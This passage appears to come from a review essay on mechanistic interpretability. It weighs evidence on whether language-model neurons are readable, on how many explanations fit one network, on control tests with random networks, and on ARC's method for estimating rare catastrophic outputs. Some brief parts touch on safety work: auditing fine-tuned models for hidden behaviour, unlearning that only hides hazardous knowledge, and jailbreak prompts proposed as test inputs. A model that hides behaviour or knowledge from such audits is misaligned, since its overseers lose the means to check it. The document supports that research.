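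If a neuron grows by offshoots, a researcher who knows one feature it responds to can search nearby for the others. In superposition, the network combines features merely because they rarely occur together, so a researcher can infer almost nothing about the others from knowing one.

The weakness of the idea is that almost any two things can be linked in enough steps, so an explanation that someone invents after seeing the end points is weak evidence. Cammarata has better evidence, because he retrained Inception V1 with its original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find as training went on. He reports that they came to respond to new things that were reasonably related to what they already responded to. But there is no comparison showing how often people would find an equally reasonable chain between two things picked at random.

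### The 90% estimate

Cammarata's figures for language models count poles, so it matters what a pole is. Most current language models use a gated neuron, which computes two weighted sums of its input $x$ and multiplies them after passing one through a smooth relative of the ReLU:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The first sum acts as a gate. When it is 3, SiLU gives 2.86, so a second sum of 2 produces an activation of 5.7 and a second sum of −2 produces −5.7. When the first sum is −3, the same second sums produce only −0.3 and 0.3. A gated neuron can therefore have a large positive or a large negative activation, and these are called its two poles.

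In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

Counting by pole is more lenient than counting by neuron. If 90% of poles had one main job and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both poles would have one main job in only 81% of neurons, and even then the two jobs could be unrelated. Counting by pole is still reasonable, because an observer can tell from the sign of the activation which pole is active. But the 90% figure isn't directly comparable to the 2023 scores, because they measure different things.

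The estimate also depends on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines of the period. An automated tool also listed some unrelated functions for it, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata warns against relying on the exact percentage, which he included because early readers wanted a rough number. He cares more about why things share a neuron. That is reasonable, but his main claim about language models still rests on judgements that he and his colleagues made and that outsiders have yet to repeat.

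### Goodfire's tests

Goodfire published a more systematic study a month later. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, with Cammarata among the co-authors, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The team named three ways in which neurons could have turned out to be useless for interpretation, and tested for each:

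- Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, so that only groups of neurons or directions in activation space meant anything.
- A neuron might be strongly active on inputs too varied for any short description.
- Descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron activates, and how strongly.

For the first test, they set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero each time the model ran, and this raised its loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.5, that is an increase of 0.07, which lowers the probability of the right token by about 7% on a typical prediction. A neuron therefore has most of its effect when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

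This leaves much less to interpret in a neuron, because its weak and often confusing activations matter little on average. But an average can hide rare failures. If removing the weak activations ruined one prediction in a thousand, adding 10 to its loss, the average loss would rise by only 0.01.

For the second test, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped the neuron's activations into modes, each with its own pattern of connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, but they find that even these have few modes.

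For the third, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A second model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would activate on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This is an easy test, because even a description as loose as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones. A 5% error rate would also produce many false alarms in ordinary use, where strong activations are rare. If a neuron were strongly active in one passage in 10,000, a model that wrongly flagged 5% of the others would raise about 500 false alarms for every real case.

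Simulation is more demanding. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, measured the damage to the model's predictions, and put back activations that a model had guessed from the description alone. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage they estimated could be repaired. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that a description can be right about unseen text more extreme than any of the examples behind it. However, the test covers only text written to fit the description, so it doesn't show what else might activate the neuron.

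### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working at Anthropic, reached a similar view of neurons by a different route. Most earlier studies asked what makes a neuron activate. Shone and Dunlap also ask what it contributes once it is active. Its contribution to the residual stream is

$$\Delta r = a(x)\,w$$

where the activation $a$ depends on the input but the output vector $w$ is fixed. However varied the texts that activate it, a neuron can only add or subtract different amounts of one vector.

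Their example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It is active for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", although judged by its inputs alone it looks like a textbook polysemantic neuron. Many earlier studies relied on automated descriptions of what activates a neuron, and such a description of this neuron does not mention the name.

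A fixed vector could still combine two unrelated concepts, in which case the neuron would add both every time. Shone and Dunlap looked for this and found it in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Later layers could still use a neuron's single output in different ways depending on context, so this result doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. "John" is also an easy case, because layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, where an output vector translates fairly directly into words.

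Shone and Dunlap also address the worry that a concept's direction changes from layer to layer. They inserted neurons' outputs at other layers and found that each output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If this holds up, a researcher can use one set of labels throughout the model.

Facts are still spread over many neurons, as the earlier critics said. But the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it. Someone studying how a model recalls that Paris is the capital of France would have to examine many neurons but could make sense of most of them.

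Neurons chosen this way have some practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text without any training. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, the same kind of simple method that beat sparse autoencoders in the test by Smith and colleagues. When Shone and Dunlap added the neurons' output vectors to a model's activations to change its behaviour, the vectors worked about as well as those that other methods find by training. They also used neurons to audit fine-tuned models for hidden behaviour.

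### Circuits made of neurons

A model's behaviour depends on many neurons at once, so reading single neurons is only a start. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons it takes to account for one behaviour, and whether fewer autoencoder features would be enough. Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". The measure $m$ is the gap between the two verbs' scores before the model converts them into probabilities.

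To test a proposed circuit $C$, they replace the activation of everything outside it with that component's average over a dataset. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's preference that survives:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced by its average. If the full model favoured "are" by 4 points, the averaged model by 0 and the circuit by 3.6, faithfulness would be 0.9. In the reverse test, they remove the circuit, keep everything else, and check that the preference disappears.

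Two changes of method made neurons look much better. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output after the layer had combined its neurons and projected them into the residual stream, where the coordinates have no special role. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that step, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also changed how they pick the neurons. They multiply the change in a neuron's activation between the singular and plural versions of a sentence by the slope of $m$ with respect to that activation. They calculate the slope in a simplified copy of the model, with the nonlinear steps held fixed, but run the final test on the original model.

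With both changes, about 200 of the 458,752 neurons that Llama 3.1 8B has at each token reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller. This removes one of the main arguments for autoencoders, that they explain behaviour more compactly, although the evidence comes from four simple sentence patterns.

To test whether a compact circuit is also readable, Arora and colleagues traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the activation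 of one neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead for more than half of 50 such questions.

These interventions show that some neurons have the roles described. But they did not cover the other 234 neurons, more than nine-tenths of the circuit, and intervening on one of the six groups (for the concept of a state) did not change the model's top answer. The links between neurons are even harder to interpret, because when the researchers tried to prune them in the agreement task, they had to keep roughly 100,000 for faithfulness to stay above 80%. The researchers concede that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and think neurons should be grouped automatically and the groups described instead.

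### Larger models use more neurons per token

The most direct reply to Goodfire so far also concerns the number of neurons. A group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that all of the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one model. The group tested 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many of the most active neurons each model had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

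The share of neurons falls as models grow. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it drops from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs still rises about twentyfold. The same thing happens in every family of ordinary, non-expert models that the group tested:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
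| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may arise because larger models start with a lower loss, which makes a 2.9% rise a smaller absolute amount and a stricter test. This is unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase. A full account of a single prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model would have to cover some 286,000 neurons, even if each were easy to read. The circuits that Arora and colleagues found are much smaller because each accounts for one contrast, such as "is" against "are", with everything else held at its average.

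inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's headline figure leaves something out. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested has a shared expert that is active on every token, and they did not touch it. With its neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8% for the other experts alone. If one ranks all the neurons together, it needs 12%.

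The router may make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because a neuron that receives only a narrow range of tokens can respond only to that range. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

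These results don't show that neurons are unreadable, because the group counted neurons without examining what they mean. It plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure. It invited Goodfire to respond, but the post drew no comments in the days after it appeared. Cammarata's earlier remarks about scores partly answer the study, because he treats any single measure of cleanliness as a rough guide, but they don't address the number of neurons.

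### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors accepts superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, which puts her between the two camps. Her argument applies to well-trained networks that are close to full capacity, because a network with spare capacity does not need to compress anything.

A rough calculation shows why the noise that worries Linsefors could be serious. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically overlap by about 1/64, which is negligible. But if 4,096 equally strong signals were present at once in random directions, their overlaps with any other direction would typically add up to 64 × 1/64 = 1, as much as a real signal. A network can cope with some of this noise, but superposition in the neurons would add to it, and Linsefors thinks that correcting the errors would probably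 take more resources than superposition saved.

She also cites VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components. It found fewer active components than neurons in the MLP layers. One would expect the reverse if the layers represented many more features than they have neurons. However, the count would miss any components that VPD fails to find.

Language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons. They could do this by representing each fact with a combination of neurons, since 100 neurons form 161,700 different groups of three. The pentagon in the toy model also used combinations, and its neurons had no meaning of their own. But if one neuron represents France and another represents capital cities, we can read the combination by reading each neuron. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap found behind facts fit this description fairly well.

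### Where the two camps agree and differ

Both sides now accept that some neurons are polysemantic and that most behaviour involves many neurons. Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question (*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture, while Chris Potts of Stanford and Jacob Hilton of ARC were more critical.

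They still disagree about which parts to start from. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published two months before Cammarata's essay, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) take it as established that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on context. That is compatible with much of what Shone and Dunlap found, since a neuron can add the same vector every time and still serve several computations. Shone and Dunlap call such a neuron readable because they know what it adds. Turner and colleagues want a description of the network that holds in every context, so they consider a neuron whose role changes with context the wrong unit.

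Turner and colleagues also raise a problem that better units would not solve. Suppose one component adds the vector $w$ to the residual stream and a later one reads the stream along the direction $r$. The strength of their connection is $r \cdot w$. Because so many components share so few dimensions, many of these products are far from zero even when the two components are unrelated. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. A researcher who looked only at the weights could mistake an interference weight for part of the model's reasoning. In an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

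In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the user testingthewaters (2026) accepts Goodfire's results but notes that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations outside the training data. Goodfire's strongest evidence concerns neurons that are highly active on ordinary text. An unfamiliar input could activate two components that were never active together in training, and a previously harmless connection between them would begin to affect the output. Clear descriptions of both components would not reveal this unless someone also checked the connection.

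## How to tell whether an explanation of a network is right

Cammarata estimates that 90% of poles have one main job. Jacob Hilton of ARC has written that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026). Both could be right, because researchers can label each part of a network without knowing what the network does with the parts. For example, the labels for P and Q after step 1 are correct and identical in ARC's two-neuron network and its altered copy, but the two networks follow different rules when *a* is negative.

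Researchers have no agreed unit of understanding, so Hilton's figure is not a measurement. He also objected that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Goodfire's later tests supplied some of the missing evidence, but mostly about single neurons. An explanation of a whole behaviour is harder to check, because several explanations can fit the behaviour equally well.

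### Two explanations that fit one network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, describes a very small network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1, so the output always equals the input.

A common test of a proposed circuit is to switch off everything outside it and see whether the output stays the same. Here A passes on its own, and so does B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the matter, because the two are the same size and play identical roles. Forcing one part to take a value it would not normally have does settle it:

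| Explanation | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing parts of a network one at a time can be misleading. If parts A and B can each produce the right output without the other, switching off either one leaves the output correct, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters. In a large network, a redundant part may take over only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

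This ambiguity matters for unseen inputs. Suppose that, in one of the image networks that identified fish partly by fishermen's fingers, A detects fins and B detects fingers. If fins and fingers always appear together in the training photos, "it detects fins" and "it detects fingers" explain the network's behaviour on those photos equally well. Only someone who knows about B can predict that the network will classify a photo of a hand holding a phone as a fish.

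Statisticians call a question identifiable if the available evidence allows only one answer. Whether an explanation is identifiable depends on the evidence as well as on the network. In the example, the first two columns of the table leave three candidate explanations, and the last two leave one.

### Thousands of readings of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied how common the problem is by training networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The search found 85 different circuits that each reproduced XOR perfectly. The researchers then tried to label every neuron in a circuit with a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fit its activations. On average, a circuit could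 be fully labelled in about 536 different ways.

Another XOR network from the same study shows how this can happen, because two readings of one of its neurons fit all the data. The neuron's activation is low when both inputs are 1, middling when both are 0, and high when they differ. If only the high activation counts as "on", the neuron computes XOR and the output copies it. If the middling activation also counts as "on", the neuron computes "not both", and the output can ignore it and invert a neighbouring neuron instead.

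Other readings of that network differ only in wording. For example, a neuron's function is labelled "not both" in one reading and "not both, or neither" in another, which are logically equivalent. The totals therefore overstate how much the explanations differ.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for it. To test each match, they used interchange interventions, in which they ran the network on one input, saved an activation, inserted it during a run on another input, and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried two algorithms on the first XOR network, and both passed perfectly. Between them, the algorithms fitted the network in 159 different ways, so interventions did not single out one explanation as they had in the A-and-B example.

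Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models, because nobody can search one exhaustively for explanations. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has only four outputs to match. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, and a language model does far more than that. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

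One could argue that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it is useful. Méloux and colleagues draw a comparison with classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world differently but make identical predictions. This comparison works only for explanations that agree on every input, and the fins and fingers explanations don't.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic, arguing in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a network is well defined. They also require explanations to be causal and falsifiable. Their claim about fit is compatible with the XOR results, since many explanations can fit equally well.

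### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photos of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photos. The analysis had tested many tiny regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand tests produce about 50 false positives.

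Méloux and colleagues tested interpretability methods for the same kind of error by applying them to networks with random weights. They trained linear probes to detect whether a film review was positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an early Google language model, and from those of 100 copies of BERT with randomised weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing. But on no layer did they do significantly better, in the statistical sense, than probes on the random copies, although the later layers showed a trend in that direction.

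A random network can pass such a test because it preserves information about its input. Even with random weights, each word has its own vector, so a probe can learn that the vector for "terrible" goes with bad film reviews. Because the probe learns this from its own labelled examples, its success is weak evidence of what BERT has learned.

Tests of other claims gave more mixed results. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in BERT's middle layers. In another test, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model. Others have offered this kind of evidence for a map of the world inside language models. The model's word vectors accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed them. Layers with random weights reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers did somewhat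 better. The difference was clear by the last layers, so the trained layers do add geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, and so do searches for a given algorithm. Méloux and colleagues cite a study in which such searches succeeded on random networks.

The most direct control is to run the whole analysis again on randomised copies of the network. If $T$ is the score of an explanation and there are $B$ copies, then

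$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with a score of at least } T}{B + 1}$$

estimates how often a random network would do as well. If three of 100 copies match the trained network's score, $\hat{p}$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, provided that none of them matches the real score.

Other controls test more specific claims. Researchers can randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels, or use a checkpoint from partway through training. They can also rotate the activations at random, which preserves all the information but mixes the neurons. This rotation tests claims about neurons, because descriptions of real neurons should be clearly better than descriptions of arbitrary directions. Several of these controls need no retraining and take very little compute, even for large models.

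A control of this kind rules out explanations that would fit almost any network, but it may leave several that fit only the trained one. To narrow these down, Méloux and colleagues recommend a wider range of interventions. If more than one still fits, they want researchers to report them all.

### What each test can prove

Researchers often describe an explanation as "validated" without saying how, although the available tests support quite different conclusions:

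| Test | What success shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict when a neuron is active | The description fits the neuron's inputs | What the neuron does to the output |
| Change a part and observe the output | The output depends on that part | Other parts that do the same job |
| Ask people to recognise the pattern | The pattern makes sense to people | Whether people can predict the network's behaviour from it |
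| Predict behaviour on unusual prompts | The explanation holds beyond familiar text | Prompts that nobody has tried |

Goodfire's 95% figure comes from a test of whether descriptions predict when neurons are active. Such a test could miss what the "John" neuron does.

Interventions give better evidence about what affects the output, but they can also mislead. Inserting an artificial activation may trigger a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs. The output can then change as predicted even though the explanation is wrong about how the network normally works.

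### Asking people

Interpretability is supposed to help people understand networks, but few studies of neurons and learned features have asked large numbers of people to judge them. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 people for three experiments on two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Some participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Others did the same task with directions from a learned dictionary instead of neurons.

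In the first experiment, if the strongly activating images all showed fish and the others all showed monkeys, people could pick the right image by its subject without noticing any finer pattern. To prevent this, the researchers matched the subjects of the two groups as closely as they could in the other two experiments.

| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, subjects not matched | 78.8% correct | 83.5% correct |
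| ResNet50, subjects matched | 76.2% correct | 85.1% correct |
| VGG16, subjects matched | 77.1% correct | 81.5% correct |

Guessing would give 50%, so the gap is larger than it looks. If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, 76.2% correct means that they recognised it 52% of the time, and 85.1% means 70%. People did better with dictionary directions from deeper layers, but there was no significant trend with depth for neurons. The choice of unit also affected the comparison between networks. ResNet50 seemed easier to understand when people judged dictionary directions, but the two networks were about equal when people judged neurons.

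These results support the view that neurons are the wrong unit, but the evidence has limits. Colin and colleagues inspected the trials and concluded that matching the subjects had only partly worked. They also didn't test a dictionary for a whole layer. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. This is a fair comparison with the neuron, but it doesn't show how understandable a full dictionary would be. And because the participants saw only images with very high or very low activations, the experiments don't show whether people could predict what either network would do.

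In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared the most important neurons in AlexNet, an older image network, with its most important principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components captured more of what the network does and strongly affected its output, and people in a user study found them significantly easier to interpret.

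A layer can't have more principal components than neurons, so the components' advantage can't come from separating features that outnumber the neurons. AlexNet's features may just not line up with its neurons, like the sum and difference of $x$ and $y$ in the multiplication example. So the study is evidence against reading AlexNet one neuron at a time, but not necessarily evidence for superposition. Goodfire and Anthropic's researchers base most of their case for neurons on language models, which neither study covers.

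A more demanding test of an explanation is whether people can use what they learn from it. Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters study concepts from AlphaZero, the company's chess-playing system, by solving puzzles instead of reading descriptions. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the grandmasters got better at such puzzles, and their comments suggested that they grasped some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, though it was hard to tell how complete their understanding was. Their improvement is still better evidence than a plausible label, because they had to apply the concepts to chess positions.

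### Choosing the prompts

In November 2026, testingthewaters argued that how readable neurons look depends largely on the prompts researchers test them on. We judge a theory by how well it predicts new situations, and ordinary text contains few of them. The post's baseline is that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than we could learn by reading the prompt. Knowing that a Colorado neuron is active while the model reads about Denver doesn't meet this standard, since anyone can see what the passage is about.

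The post suggests several kinds of prompt on which explanations might fail:

- sequences with a newly invented rule that the model has to work out from the prompt
- random words strung together
- rare tokens and phrases that are known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other texts that developers emphasise late in training
- jailbreaks and malicious requests

testingthewaters didn't run these tests, so the post is an argument about missing evidence and not a finding that neurons become unreadable. It also applies equally to sparse autoencoders and probes. Smith and colleagues have already tested both on unfamiliar jailbreaks, so such tests are possible.

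Neurons have been useful in one test that required more than reading the prompt. Shone and Dunlap studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models scored lower on a test of that knowledge, but most of the methods they tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how. Someone who looked only at the scores could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone and would not resurface on other prompts.

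### Beating random sampling

ARC wants an explanation to estimate what a network will do more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, with Hilton among the co-authors, apply this standard to rare disasters. Suppose $M$ is a model, $D$ is a distribution of inputs, and $C$ is a detector that outputs 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The probability of a catastrophe is then

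$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[C(M(x))]$$

When catastrophes are rare, estimating their rate by drawing inputs at random and counting failures is far too slow for a developer who wants to keep adjusting the model to lower that rate. If one input in a million leads to a catastrophe, it takes about 100 million samples to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%.

Understanding the network's structure could make it much faster to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ inputs to detect an event this rare, but about three million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

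The saving depends on the explanation being right. If the conditions tended to occur together and the true rate was one in a billion, the estimate would be a billion times too low, and three million samples would almost certainly not reveal the mistake. The explanation must therefore show that the conditions are independent because of how the network works, and labelling the network's parts would not show this. The standard also depends on the choice of input distribution $D$, so a good estimate for ordinary prompts may be uninformative about unusual ones. ARC plans to address this by searching for distributions on which the model is most likely to fail.

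Neyman and colleagues don't expect people to understand such explanations, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use them to produce the estimate. Most interpretability research aims for partial understanding by people, whereas ARC aims for full understanding by an algorithm. By ARC's standard, finding thousands of readable neurons is little progress if nobody can calculate from them how often the model will fail, which helps explain Hilton's low figure.

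Under this standard, researchers can check estimates against sampling whenever the event is common enough, but the standard is very hard to meet. ARC expects to prove only that its methods can match sampling in general, though it hopes they will do much better on real trained networks. In 2025 it reported progress on MLPs with random weights and on trained two-layer MLPs, which are far simpler than any language model.

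## The case that data and objective determine behaviour

Nobody can yet predict from a language model's weights how it will behave on most inputs. We could predict its behaviour without interpreting the weights if the training data and objective determined it. Betker (2023), in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, put this view strongly after nearly a year of training generative models at OpenAI. He wrote that, given the same data, enough weights and enough training, almost every model "converges to the same point". He had seen quite different architectures produce the same images. He concluded that architecture and optimiser affect only how efficiently a model fits its data, and that names like ChatGPT and Claude really refer to datasets.

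The post reports no measurements and leaves out the objective. Olmo 3's developers found that training on the same kind of good answers could lower or raise the model's performance, depending on how they used those answers in training. The stronger version of the view is therefore that data and objective together determine behaviour.

### Why there is one best prediction

Suppose that "The capital of Australia is" appears many times in the training text, followed by "Canberra" 70% of the time and by "Sydney" 30% of the time. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the share of cases in which token $y$ follows context $x$ in the data, and $q(y \mid x)$ the model's probability for it. The average loss in that context, called the cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

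$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log q(y \mid x) = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the data are, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the data's. It is zero if the two match exactly and positive otherwise. In nats, the units that go with natural logarithms, the losses are:

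| Probability of "Canberra", "Sydney" | Loss | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.65, 0.35 | 0.616 | 0.006 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.154 |

The last model favours the right city but has a higher loss than one that guesses evenly, because it is too confident. Only the first model reaches the minimum loss. The calculation does not depend on the number of layers or the choice of optimiser, so any two models that reach the minimum give the same probabilities in this context. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, conclude more generally that language models would all converge to the same distribution if they could fit the data perfectly.

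Other objectives, including the rewards of reinforcement learning, have different optima. If a model received one point for each correct next word, its best policy would be to write "Canberra" every time, which would average 0.7 points. Writing the two cities in the proportions of the data would average 0.58.

### Whether separately trained language models agree

Real models never fit their data perfectly, so how closely they agree has to be measured. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on tests such as common-sense questions. Models with the same pretraining data fell on nearly the same curve, whatever their size or optimiser settings. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a lot, but replacing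 a transformer with Mamba, an architecture that processes text very differently, barely moved it.

This is good evidence for Betker's view, because the tests differ from the training text. If two models have the same data and reach the same training loss, they should do about equally well on the tests. But the curves show average losses, and two models with equal averages can still answer particular questions differently. Some publicly released models were also far from the expected curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this is because those models use the same weights to read tokens and to predict them.

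Fehlauer and colleagues directly compared the predictions of Pythia models, whose developers had trained each size several times from different random starting points. They measured the KL divergence between runs, averaged over 4,662 tokens of text. At first the runs agreed only because each gave all tokens nearly equal probability. They became more alike as they learned how common each token is, then less alike as they began to use context. Their losses fell throughout, so models can fit the data better while agreeing less with each other.

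Later in training, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they began. The runs agreed most closely on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the". On rare tokens, they ended further apart than they started. The largest model had only 410 million parameters, so the study doesn't show how closely today's models would agree. The pattern still fits the cross-entropy argument, since runs agreed more closely where the model had more capacity and more data relevant to the prediction.

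### Image models with no training photos in common

Betker's own example was image generators, which researchers have tested closely. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many steps. If two models start from the same noise and the steps add no further randomness, any difference between the results comes from the models.

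*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found that diffusion models with different architectures and training procedures turned the same noise into nearly identical images. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) found that even two networks trained on separate sets of about 100,000 face photos produced nearly the same face from the same noise. That face resembled nothing in either set. Networks trained on 100 photos or fewer instead reproduced their own training photos.

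*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) traces much of this agreement to simple statistics of the training images. The researchers trained convolutional networks and transformers on two separate sets of 30,000 faces. A linear formula that uses only the average image and the way pixels vary together predicted much of what the networks generated. These statistics are almost the same in two large random samples of faces. When the researchers divided the photos so that the statistics differed, the models agreed much less. This is stronger evidence than comparing finished models, because the researchers changed the data and observed the effect.

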